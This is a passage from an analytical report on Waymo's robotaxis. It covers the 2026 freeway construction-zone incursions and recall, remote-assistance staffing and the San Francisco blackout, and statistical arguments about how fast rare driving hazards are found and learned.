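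The DMV had no authority over the freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but Waymo stopped driverless service on them too, to "evaluate our performance". On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 cars for entering closed freeway lanes. As with the floods, Waymo's interim remedy was to avoid the setting, and at the end of November Rivers reported that the company was still working on a lasting one.

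Accounts of these weeks differ on several points. Some differences come from confusing the date of an event with the date it became public. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* also mentions a report that gave a smaller number of recalled cars.

| Point | What sources give | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars enter a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame | 5 November (Potter); the week before 17 November (KQED) | 9 November, the date in Waymo's recall filing for an incursion by three cars |
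| A car tries to pass the traffic break | 6 November (Potter); a day after the three-car incursion (Rivers) | 10 November |
| California's order | 11 or 17 November | It took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November |
| Waymo's pause in all markets | 17 November (Aguilar Prieto); 18 November (Hogan) | Announced by 17 November |
| The recall | 19 November (Waymo, quoted by Wilkins); 20 November (Claims Journal) | Waymo filed on 19 November, and the press reported it the next day |
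| Cars recalled | 4,488 or 3,871 | 4,488; the smaller number belongs to the June recall |
| Waymo's operating areas | 13 (Aguilar Prieto); 15 (Potter) | Unclear, but five had freeway service on either count |

The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways, while the November recall appears to have covered the whole fleet, including sixth-generation cars. The 617 additional cars in the November recall therefore do not mean that the freeway problem had spread.

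The DMV had not announced an end to the order by 5 December 2026, so it was apparently still in force. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways, and it has given no timetable.

### Was it dangerous?

Waymo said the October and November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it listed none in its report on the April and May incursions. In July, Barmann noted that the freeway problems had not killed or injured anyone.

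The four groups of incidents add up to 24 incursions without a reported collision, which is only somewhat reassuring. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision in each incursion could still be as high as one in eight. Even that figure holds only if the incursions were independent, and several cars entered closed lanes on the same day. Construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the DMV had good reason to act before someone was hurt.

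Eleven incidents in six weeks, after a recall for much the same problem, are too many to treat as unrelated accidents. Potter quotes Waymo as calling them "largely isolated incidents", and they were rare compared with the number of trips. That comparison helps estimate how often a passenger will encounter the problem, but it doesn't show that the incidents were unrelated.

It is harder to tell whether the June repair helped. Waymo listed 13 incursions between 11 April and 18 May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, two periods of nearly equal length. But the fleet was larger in the autumn and may have driven many more freeway miles, and neither count comes with the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Both periods begin with an incident or a cluster of incidents, so they are a poor sample of ordinary driving. The repair may have prevented many incursions, but not enough to satisfy the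 DMV.

### Safety or retreat?

This record can be read as evidence that the boundary worked. Waymo excluded the flood-prone roads on the day of the incident and restricted freeway driving the day after the May incursions. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they crash much less often than human drivers. There is no comparable way to handle people who drive badly near roadworks. They keep using the freeway until police catch them or they crash, and taking one of them off the road does not stop the others.

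The events of the autumn fit this reading less well. Waymo recorded eight incidents over five weeks and responded with an update while its cars kept driving on freeways. In California, the DMV ended driverless service, and Waymo announced its pause elsewhere only after the order. A boundary protects people only if someone is willing to move it in time, and a company that earns money from longer trips has a reason to wait. Waymo may have judged that the update would be enough. That was a reasonable hope, but testing it around road crews was risky.

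The other reading is that expanding where the cars may drive exposes failures that earlier mileage did not predict. Waymo had years of freeway testing and well over 100 million rider-only miles on city streets before its cars drove into the Phoenix construction zones. Yet it had to withdraw from freeways within about six months of offering freeway rides to the public, and again within four months of returning.

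Testing could have missed the problem for fairly ordinary reasons. A trained driver may take over as the car approaches the cones, which keeps the test safe but leaves engineers to work out what the car would have done. Test fleets are also small. Suppose a car enters a closed lane once every million freeway miles on average. In a test programme of half a million miles, there would be about a 61 percent chance (e^(−0.5)) that it never happened. In a commercial fleet that drove a million freeway miles a week, it would happen about once a week.

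Waymo's own researchers list construction zones among the difficult scenes they search for in driving logs, so the company knew about this kind of hazard before it opened freeways to its robotaxis. But it lacked a good estimate of how often its cars would mishandle roadworks at freeway speeds, with a large fleet driving in many cities.

Both readings can be true, since the boundary protects average safety by limiting where the cars can go. The first withdrawal would look like a sensible pause if the cars had handled closures well when they returned. The second withdrawal makes that harder to argue, because Waymo had already made a repair while the cars were off the freeway, and it was not good enough. A third return would be much better evidence, especially if Waymo also published its incursions per freeway mile.

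Robotaxis withdrawn from freeways still face some of the same hazards. Hogan notes that the fleet now runs mainly on local roads and minor state highways, which also have cones, closed lanes and police officers. The cars drive more slowly there and can stop in a shorter distance, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone. But trips that would have used the freeway now take streets with more intersections and pedestrians. Human drivers have fewer deaths per mile on freeways than on other roads, so the detour may undo some of the safety gained by avoiding freeway roadworks.

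Politicians have started to ask for limits on robotaxis at certain times as well as in certain places. After disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to heavy congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked state regulators for rules covering large events and emergencies, Barmann reports. Such rules could work well for a fireworks display, whose date and place are known in advance, but they would help less in a sudden power cut, when the cars are already on the streets.

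Waymo seems to have recognised this limit in its June remedy. It tried to keep cars out of freeway construction zones, and it also gave its remote assistants more ability to help any car that entered one anyway.

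## How much do robotaxis depend on remote staff?

When a robotaxi meets roadworks, a dead traffic light or anything else its software can't confidently interpret, it can send a request for help to a remote worker. The American operators all employ such workers, but they don't publish how often their cars need help. Much of the public evidence comes from two inquiries in early 2026, one by a US senator and one by California and San Francisco officials after a power cut left Waymo cars stuck at intersections.

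### How a car asks for help

Seven companies, including the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Waymo wrote that its agents respond to requests from the cars' software rather than watching the cars for problems. The software sends a request when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue without help. Each request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question.

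The agent looks at the car's camera views and sensor data. At Zoox, the agent can also see the car's planned movements. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. In others, the agent answers a yes-or-no question about the scene or suggests a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes, and it can delay following the advice or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

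Waymo says advice arrives on average in "a matter of seconds", and that the software resolves the vast majority of its own requests before anyone answers. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. The NTSB reported that after the Santa Monica crash in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

If the connection fails, the car has to reach safety by itself. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars would keep driving until they found a suitable place to stop. Remote staff can also be slow to answer even when the connection is good. Waymo's letter gives no limit on how long a car will wait for an answer, which mattered a great deal in San Francisco.

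### Advice and remote driving

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars, which its letter describes as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its agents can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had done this only in training. Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide in China also use remote operators who can drive the cars.

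Remote driving has caused crashes even at these speeds. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car had passengers. According to Tesla's account of the January crash, on Platform Aeronaut, the operator took over while the car was stopped, so following that rule did not prevent the crash.

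Electrek (2026) counted a third such crash, in Houston, among Tesla's 22 incident reports. Three out of 22 is a high share for something the company rarely does. This may be partly because operators take over when a car is already stuck somewhere awkward.

Critics argue that even remote advice makes a car less autonomous than its operator claims. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2, where a person supervises, for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. Changing Lanes instead compares the remote agents to air traffic controllers.

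In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposes a more useful test, based on what the car does while it waits. Under this test, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition is properly Level 4. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over on request. Outsiders can check this by watching the car, without knowing what instructions it received. In answers to senators published by Newly Possible, Smith avoids the question for legal purposes by treating the company as the driver, acting through both its software and its staff.

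### What the companies would not disclose

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions, including how many remote sessions took place per mile or trip and what proportion of them changed the car's plan (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, followed on 31 March. None of the seven had disclosed how often staff intervened.

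Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put its fleet at 3,000 cars, which works out to about 43 cars per agent on duty. The letter to Markey gives both numbers but lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among the information too sensitive to share. Waymo may have meant the ratios for particular cities and hours, which would be more informative.

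About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. It was the only one of the seven companies to use staff abroad. Markey objects that these agents may not know American road rules as well, and that distance adds delay and security risks. Waymo replies that it trains them in local rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its American team.

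The companies also reported different delays in sending information between the car and the agent:

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
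| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car travels more than four feet in that time, so the missing figure for Tesla's delay matters. Delay matters much less for the advice Waymo's agents give, because an extra tenth of a second changes little if an agent needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer. Markey acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

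When it released the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he had asked NHTSA to investigate and would introduce a bill to regulate remote staff.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes the cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they could go, a precaution Waymo had kept from its early deployment.

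According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC, some traffic signals had gone dark by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started returning cars to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at the dark intersections for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

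Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to go and move the car, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers.

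*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency thinks these numbers are too low, because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also says the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

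Emergency dispatchers trying to report stuck cars called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in support requests from its cars had also delayed its responses to hotline calls.

This was another common-mode failure, but the shared weakness was the support staff. One broken traffic light creates a few requests, which agents can easily answer, but a citywide power cut makes hundreds of cars send requests at the same time. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman says in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

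The hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. More staff on the phones might have shortened the delays in December, even if the cars had behaved the same way.

### How a queue forms

A calculation shows how quickly a surge can overwhelm a shared pool of agents. Waymo does not publish its handling times, but suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Seventy agents can then answer 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, 50 requests arrive per minute, only about 25 agents are busy at a time, and hardly any car has to wait.

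Now suppose that a power cut affects 800 of the cars, and each sends a confirmation request after every four minutes of driving. Those cars generate 200 requests a minute and the other 2,200 add about 37, for a total of 237. The agents can still answer only 140 a minute, so the queue grows by almost 100 cars a minute at first. Its growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests. The queue levels off when each affected car gets an answer about every eight minutes and spends nearly half its time standing still. If the agents serve every city from one pool, cars in Phoenix have to wait as well.

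The real surge was probably smaller than this. Even if half of the 7,000 crossings happened in the hour before Waymo suspended service, and an agent had to confirm every one, that would have added fewer than 60 requests a minute. The agents in this example could still handle those along with the 50 ordinary requests. But if each request took 60 seconds instead of 30, they could answer only 70 a minute and would fall behind. Agents may well have needed longer to judge a dark, crowded intersection, or too few of those on duty may have been certified to handle these requests.

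Poor management of the request queue could also have contributed. Smith has seen companies with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which he says can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. The order of the answers mattered in San Francisco because some robotaxis were blocking others, and a car cleared to go could not move if the one ahead was still waiting.

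Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead signals spike. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director saying that, in such an outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This fix is sensible if the software handles dark signals well. The 7,000 crossings suggest that it usually does, although agents had confirmed an unknown number of them. The fix also means that some of the cars' dependence on people was a precaution Waymo could remove.

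But this remedy only addresses power cuts. An earthquake could block streets and bring down the mobile network, so cars couldn't reach a remote agent or receive the instruction not to ask for help. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and to make companies test those plans with the city. Waymo later gave the state more information about protecting riders during disruptions, as part of a safety plan listed by CPUC (2026).

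### When the agent is wrong

Remote staff can answer quickly and still be wrong. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car illegally passed the bus with the stop arms still extended. Nobody was hurt.

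Neither of the explanations raised in Markey's report, that the agent lacked an American licence or had a slow connection, seems likely. The agent was in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was stopped long enough for four other vehicles to pass it before the agent answered. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

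The incident exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that their software will reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, because it has its own evidence that the advice is wrong. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not reliably interpret the scene. If the software cannot tell whether a bus is signalling, it has little basis for overruling a person who says that it isn't. This safeguard therefore works best against dangers the software already recognises, rather than those for which it most needs help.

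Asking for help also added a risk. While the car stood still, it was obeying the law and the children could board safely. It should have stayed there, but the wrong answer sent it past the bus. Asking would have let the car move on sooner if the bus had not been signalling, so Waymo was accepting some risk of a wrong answer in return for fewer needless delays.

That trade can be worthwhile, but the company could demand stronger evidence before a car passes a possible school bus than before it drives around a delivery van. For example, the company could require a second agent to agree, though both would see the same video and might make the same mistake.

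### What the staffing ratio reveals

Waymo's software must be doing nearly all of the driving, because the company's 70 remote agents are far too few to drive the fleet. In February 2026 the cars covered more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any time, or 23 for each agent.

The ratio is a much weaker guide to how often the cars need help, because it is consistent with anything from almost no help to an answer every few miles. Seventy agents provide 252,000 seconds of work per hour, or about ten seconds for every mile the fleet drives. If a request takes 30 seconds, they could answer about one every three miles. The true rate is probably much lower, because agents need idle time to keep waits short and some of them have other duties.

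In 2023, Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The press also reported 1.5 operations workers per car, but that figure covered a much wider support staff. According to Gizmodo, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, and the company said a session typically began every four to five miles.

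Cruise's robotaxis relied on human assistance every four to five miles, which many people took as proof that the cars were not really autonomous. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's CEO, explaining that the cars often opened a remote session before they were certain to need help, and resolved many of these sessions before a person looked. Many others were quick requests for confirmation. Vogt also saw little financial reason to make sessions much rarer, so their frequency partly reflected what the company was willing to pay for.

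Waymo has more than twice as many cars per agent as Cruise had, but this does not establish that its cars need half as much help. If Cruise's cars used assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, a group of 15 to 20 cars would have taken up 30 to 80 percent of one agent's time on average. Waymo could have reached its higher ratio partly by keeping its agents busier. A company can also raise the ratio by letting cars wait longer, or lower it by hiring extra people for emergencies, without changing the software.

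Waymo's figures are also dated. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying cars in 15 American cities, and the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October. The ratio covers only remote agents, not the workers who collect stranded cars or the firefighters who have had to move them.

The most useful disclosure would be the number of sessions per mile and the share in which a person changed what the car did, which is close to what Markey requested. Waymo says that the raw number of requests is "not material" because the software resolves most of them without an answer. This is a fair objection to publishing only the number of sessions, but publishing the share as well would largely address it. Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen substantially, and it could support that claim by publishing the trend.

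To make their figures comparable, companies would need to count the same things. Markey's letter mentions a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures probably describe different events. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. That suggests its software got better at driving around them, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

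Even a full count of sessions would not show how many were necessary. Waymo told the CPUC that an expert would have to review each stop to be sure the car could not have continued without help. Companies could have experts review a random sample of sessions and publish how often the car would otherwise have stayed stuck or made a mistake. They could also report how long cars waited for an answer, including the longest waits, because one bad evening like the one in San Francisco may barely change the average.

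California already collects some of the relevant data. Companies must report to the CPUC every stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help to proceed, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first declined to give the number of stops during the blackout. Waymo released the number three weeks later. SFMTA wants the number, place and length of all such stops made public. A bill announced in January 2026 by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) would require companies nationwide to report their mileage and unplanned stoppages. Those reports would show how often the cars get stuck, but not how often a person prevents it.

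## Do new kinds of failure become rarer as miles, data and models grow?

Companies fix many of their robotaxis' failures, so a growing fleet should have fewer new kinds of failure per mile. How quickly that rate falls depends on how many kinds of hazard exist and how rare each one is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a version of this problem at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, when they needed to estimate the probability of encountering something not yet in their sample.

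### How many surprises are left

Suppose hazard type i turns up with probability pᵢ on any given mile. The chance that it stays away for n miles and then appears on the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of first-time hazards on the next mile:

U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) uses the same formula for any sample from a large set, such as fish from a pond or words from a text. If a mile almost never contains two hazards, U(n) is also the chance that the next mile contains a type of hazard not yet seen.

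The chance that the next mile brings a new kind of hazard depends on how many rare types there are in total. Common hazards add little to that chance because the fleet has already encountered them, and any single very rare hazard adds little because it probably won't appear on the next mile.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cases in which an untested car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each expected once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers would fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each expected once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing would reveal only 1 percent of them, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

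Both cases have a finite number of equally rare hazards, so new kinds would eventually run out. But with 100,000 kinds, a fleet would have to drive about 1.2 trillion miles to encounter them all. At the four million miles a week that Waymo's fleet covered in early 2026, that would take nearly 6,000 years.

Real hazards are not equally rare, so it is more natural to assume a heavy tail, with a few fairly common types and many much rarer ones. A simple version sets the probability per mile of the i-th most common type to pᵢ = a/i², so the tenth type is 100 times rarer than the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer. After n miles, the fleet has probably met every type with a probability above 1/n, or roughly the types up to i = √(an). The remaining types have a combined probability of about a/√(an), or √(a/n). A more careful sum gives 0.89√(a/n).

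The table compares the three cases, assuming that an untested car would meet 1,000 hazards per billion miles in each.

| Miles driven so far | New kinds per billion miles: 100 equally rare kinds | 100,000 equally rare kinds | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 905 | 1,000 | 217 |
| 100 million | 368 | 999 | 69 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 990 | 22 |
| 10 billion | 0 | 905 | 7 |

With the heavy tail, progress is quick at first because a few common hazards cause most of the early trouble. After that, each tenfold increase in mileage cuts first-time hazards per mile only about threefold, since √10 is about 3.2. New kinds of hazard keep appearing indefinitely, at an ever lower rate per mile.

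A company can therefore improve while its list of strange incidents grows faster. If its fleet and accumulated mileage both grow tenfold, it will meet new hazards about a third as often per mile but drive ten times as many miles a year, so it will meet about three times as many new hazards each year.

Waymo's recalls fit this pattern closely. By November 2024, after roughly 50 million rider-only miles, its cars had shown the faults behind three recalls. Two years later the company had filed eight recalls and, judging by its recent pace, had probably driven at least 350 million miles. In the heavy-tail case, the number of kinds of failure found grows with the square root of mileage, so a sevenfold increase in miles predicts 3 × √7, or about 7.9 recalls. If new kinds had appeared at a constant rate per mile, there would have been about 21.

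Some of that agreement must be luck. Recalls are a poor count of failure types. Two of the eight concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had started driving on freeways in the meantime. A software update introduced the school-bus fault, so earlier driving could not have revealed it. The formula assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, but Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update and every change to the roads may invalidate previous experience.

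### Is the tail of driving heavy?

Koopman made the heavy-tail argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he wrote that such a tail could defeat a simple "drive/fail/fix" process and that cars would also need to detect when they were facing a surprise. But he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide that year, and there are still no good public measurements of how common each type of driving hazard is.

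The closest evidence measures how often driving behaviour becomes extreme. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a power law, a common form of heavy tail, fits the frequency of risky behaviour by both human drivers and automated cars. The data come from several continents and include Waymo's cars. This frequency is different from the number of kinds of hazard, because two drivers who follow too closely, one at ten feet and the other at five, present the same kind of hazard.

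A company could apply Good and Turing's method to its own records. They estimate U(n) as N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. If a company's fleet has recorded 30 kinds of failure in 100 million miles, 12 of them only once, the company should expect about 12 new kinds in the next 100 million miles at its current rate of discovery.

The share of failure types seen only once also hints at the shape of the tail. As the fleet drives more, that share settles at about half if the probability of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i², but falls towards zero if the set of hazards is finite. If companies published these counts, outsiders could estimate how much remains to be found without knowing the technical details of each failure.

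*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the Good-Turing estimate converges on the right answer when the tail is heavy, almost as fast as any method can. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) extends the idea to samples that can contain several types at once, as a mile of driving can. But it also proves that no estimate is reliably accurate without some assumption about the probabilities. Mileage alone therefore can't rule out a large number of hazards much rarer than any the fleet has met.

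The number of types of failure also depends on how narrowly each type is defined. If one car passes a school bus because its software put clearing the road first, and another does so because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, the two failures could count as one type or two. Finer categories make the tail of rare failures look longer.

### When one example is not enough

The formula describes failures only if engineers fix every hazard as soon as a car meets it and each fix is permanent. Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses shows how optimistic this assumption is. Koopman suspects that end-to-end networks make the problem worse, because engineers have to work out which new training data would remove a bad behaviour. Even if new data stop a situation from being a corner case under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, the car may still handle it badly.

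*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) offers a way to relax the assumption that one example of a hazard is enough. It uses the probability of situations that have appeared fewer than some minimum number of times, rather than only those that have never appeared. In the heavy-tail case, if the software needs ten examples of each hazard instead of one, unsolved hazards will be about 3.5 times as frequent at any given mileage, but their frequency will still fall by a factor of about three with each tenfold increase in miles.

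Hazards that retraining cannot fix would matter more than a heavy tail of fixable ones, which only slows the decline in failures. If unfixable hazards account for a tenth of the original failures, the failure rate can never fall below a tenth of its starting level.

The assumption can also be too pessimistic. A repair may prevent failures that no car has yet had. For example, software that learns to give a towed pickup more room may also handle an oddly loaded trailer. If repairs often generalise like this, failures will fall faster than the formula predicts.

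### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that software has difficulty learning from dangerous events because they are so uncommon, even when the data contain them. Henry Liu, whose criticisms of Waymo's benchmark appeared earlier, thinks this is a bigger problem than the shape of the tail.

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is the direction the parameters should move to improve the network's performance on that example. The program then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the average direction.

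Suppose one driving clip in a million shows a dangerous event, and each training batch contains 1,000 clips. Only about one batch in 1,000 will include such an event, and its gradient will be averaged with those of 999 ordinary clips. The ordinary clips contain little information about avoiding crashes, but their gradients still push the parameters in various directions, which adds noise.

Liu and Feng quantify this noise. Let ρ be the share of examples that are critical, and suppose the ordinary examples contribute nothing useful on average. Setting the ordinary examples' gradients to zero then leaves the average direction unchanged but reduces its variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If ρ is one in a million, training on everything needs at least a million times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well.

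That factor also depends on critical and ordinary examples having gradients of similar size. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Later, once the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples might produce much smaller gradients.

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, give a reason the noise may persist. A driver could often safely do several things, such as merge now or wait, but the recording shows only one of them. The network therefore keeps receiving conflicting corrections about common scenes even after it has learned them perfectly.

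In a simple model, 90 percent of examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, and the rest are spread across a heavy tail of rare types. Over T training steps, the useful signal for a rare type with probability p grows in proportion to pT, while the noise grows in proportion to √T. Learning that type therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p², so a hazard ten times rarer takes a hundred times as long to learn.

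If the probability of the i-th hazard is proportional to 1/i², the error falls only as T^(−1/4), so cutting it tenfold would take 10,000 times as much data. Encountering the hazards is much easier, since 100 times the mileage cuts the rate of unseen ones tenfold.

This is a useful warning about collecting data indiscriminately, but a poor forecast for driving. In the model, the correct answers for different rare examples can be unrelated, so learning one may not help with the next. On a road, a fallen ladder and a fallen mattress call for much the same response. Mobileye also promotes its own way around the problem, so it has a commercial reason to stress rival methods' weaknesses, though Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say their analysis doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

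Liu and Feng suggest that developers could train on more rare events, or build models that generalise and reason better, as people do when they learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. They also suggest that cities could make dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that warn cars about things hidden around a corner.

Training on rare events is difficult. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for rebalancing data can handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, but those in driving often exceed a million to one. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) also warned against training on crashes alone. The network also needs examples of near misses to learn what distinguishes them from collisions.

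Success adds a further difficulty. As a fleet becomes safer, it produces fewer dangerous events for its software to learn from.

### Making rare events common in simulation

In simulation, engineers can make dangerous events as frequent as they like. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing dangerous happens, so nearly all random tests cover safe cases. The informative cases are those in which the leading car brakes suddenly and the follower barely has room to stop.

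Engineers can simulate rare cases more often than they occur on the road and then adjust the measured failure rate to match their real frequency, a method called importance sampling. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one of every million episodes, and the software fails in one percent of those. Random simulation would produce one failure in 100 million runs. If violent braking occurs in half of the simulated runs, the software will fail about once every 200 runs. Multiplying that rate by the real frequency of violent braking divided by the simulated one, 10⁻⁶/0.5, gives the real failure rate of one in 100 million.

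This works well for a simple scene, but a city street involves far more than two cars, and importance sampling can become very inefficient as the number of variables grows. Liu and Feng say that many methods can handle only short scenes with few road users. In their own research, they train simulated traffic to behave dangerously, using only the critical moments.

The simulated people also have to behave like real ones. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) found that learned models of human behaviour become highly inaccurate at very low probabilities, such as one in 100 million. It proposes combining them with known rules, such as that a driver who appears to yield will not then speed up and hit the merging car. But such rules have exceptions, and a simulator that leaves out the exceptions would miss some of the worst crashes. The driver who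 hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 without braking, and then fled, broke several rules that most people follow.

Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Language models may widen the search. In Hodge and colleagues' system, one model proposes scenes from a description of the machine and its surroundings, and another criticises them. A simulator runs the revised scenes, and the system then either varies the ones that caused trouble or tries something different. The researchers report that it found more edge cases than simpler methods did. But the system is designed for autonomous machines in general, so its results are only weak evidence of how many driving hazards it would miss.

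### What larger models and more data do

Waymo ran the largest public experiment on scale in driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, trained on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

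The models' prediction error, L, fell smoothly as the computing power used for training, C, increased. The researchers fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative. The constant L∞ is the level that the error approaches but does not fall below, and including it made the curve fit much better.

That is weak evidence for the cap claim. Part of the error is unavoidable because people are unpredictable. A driver waiting at a junction may turn either way, and no amount of data will settle which. Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect limits of their own experiment, including the dataset's size, overlapping training examples, and the simplified description of each scene. Safe driving also doesn't require perfect forecasts, since a car can slow down when it can't predict what someone will do.

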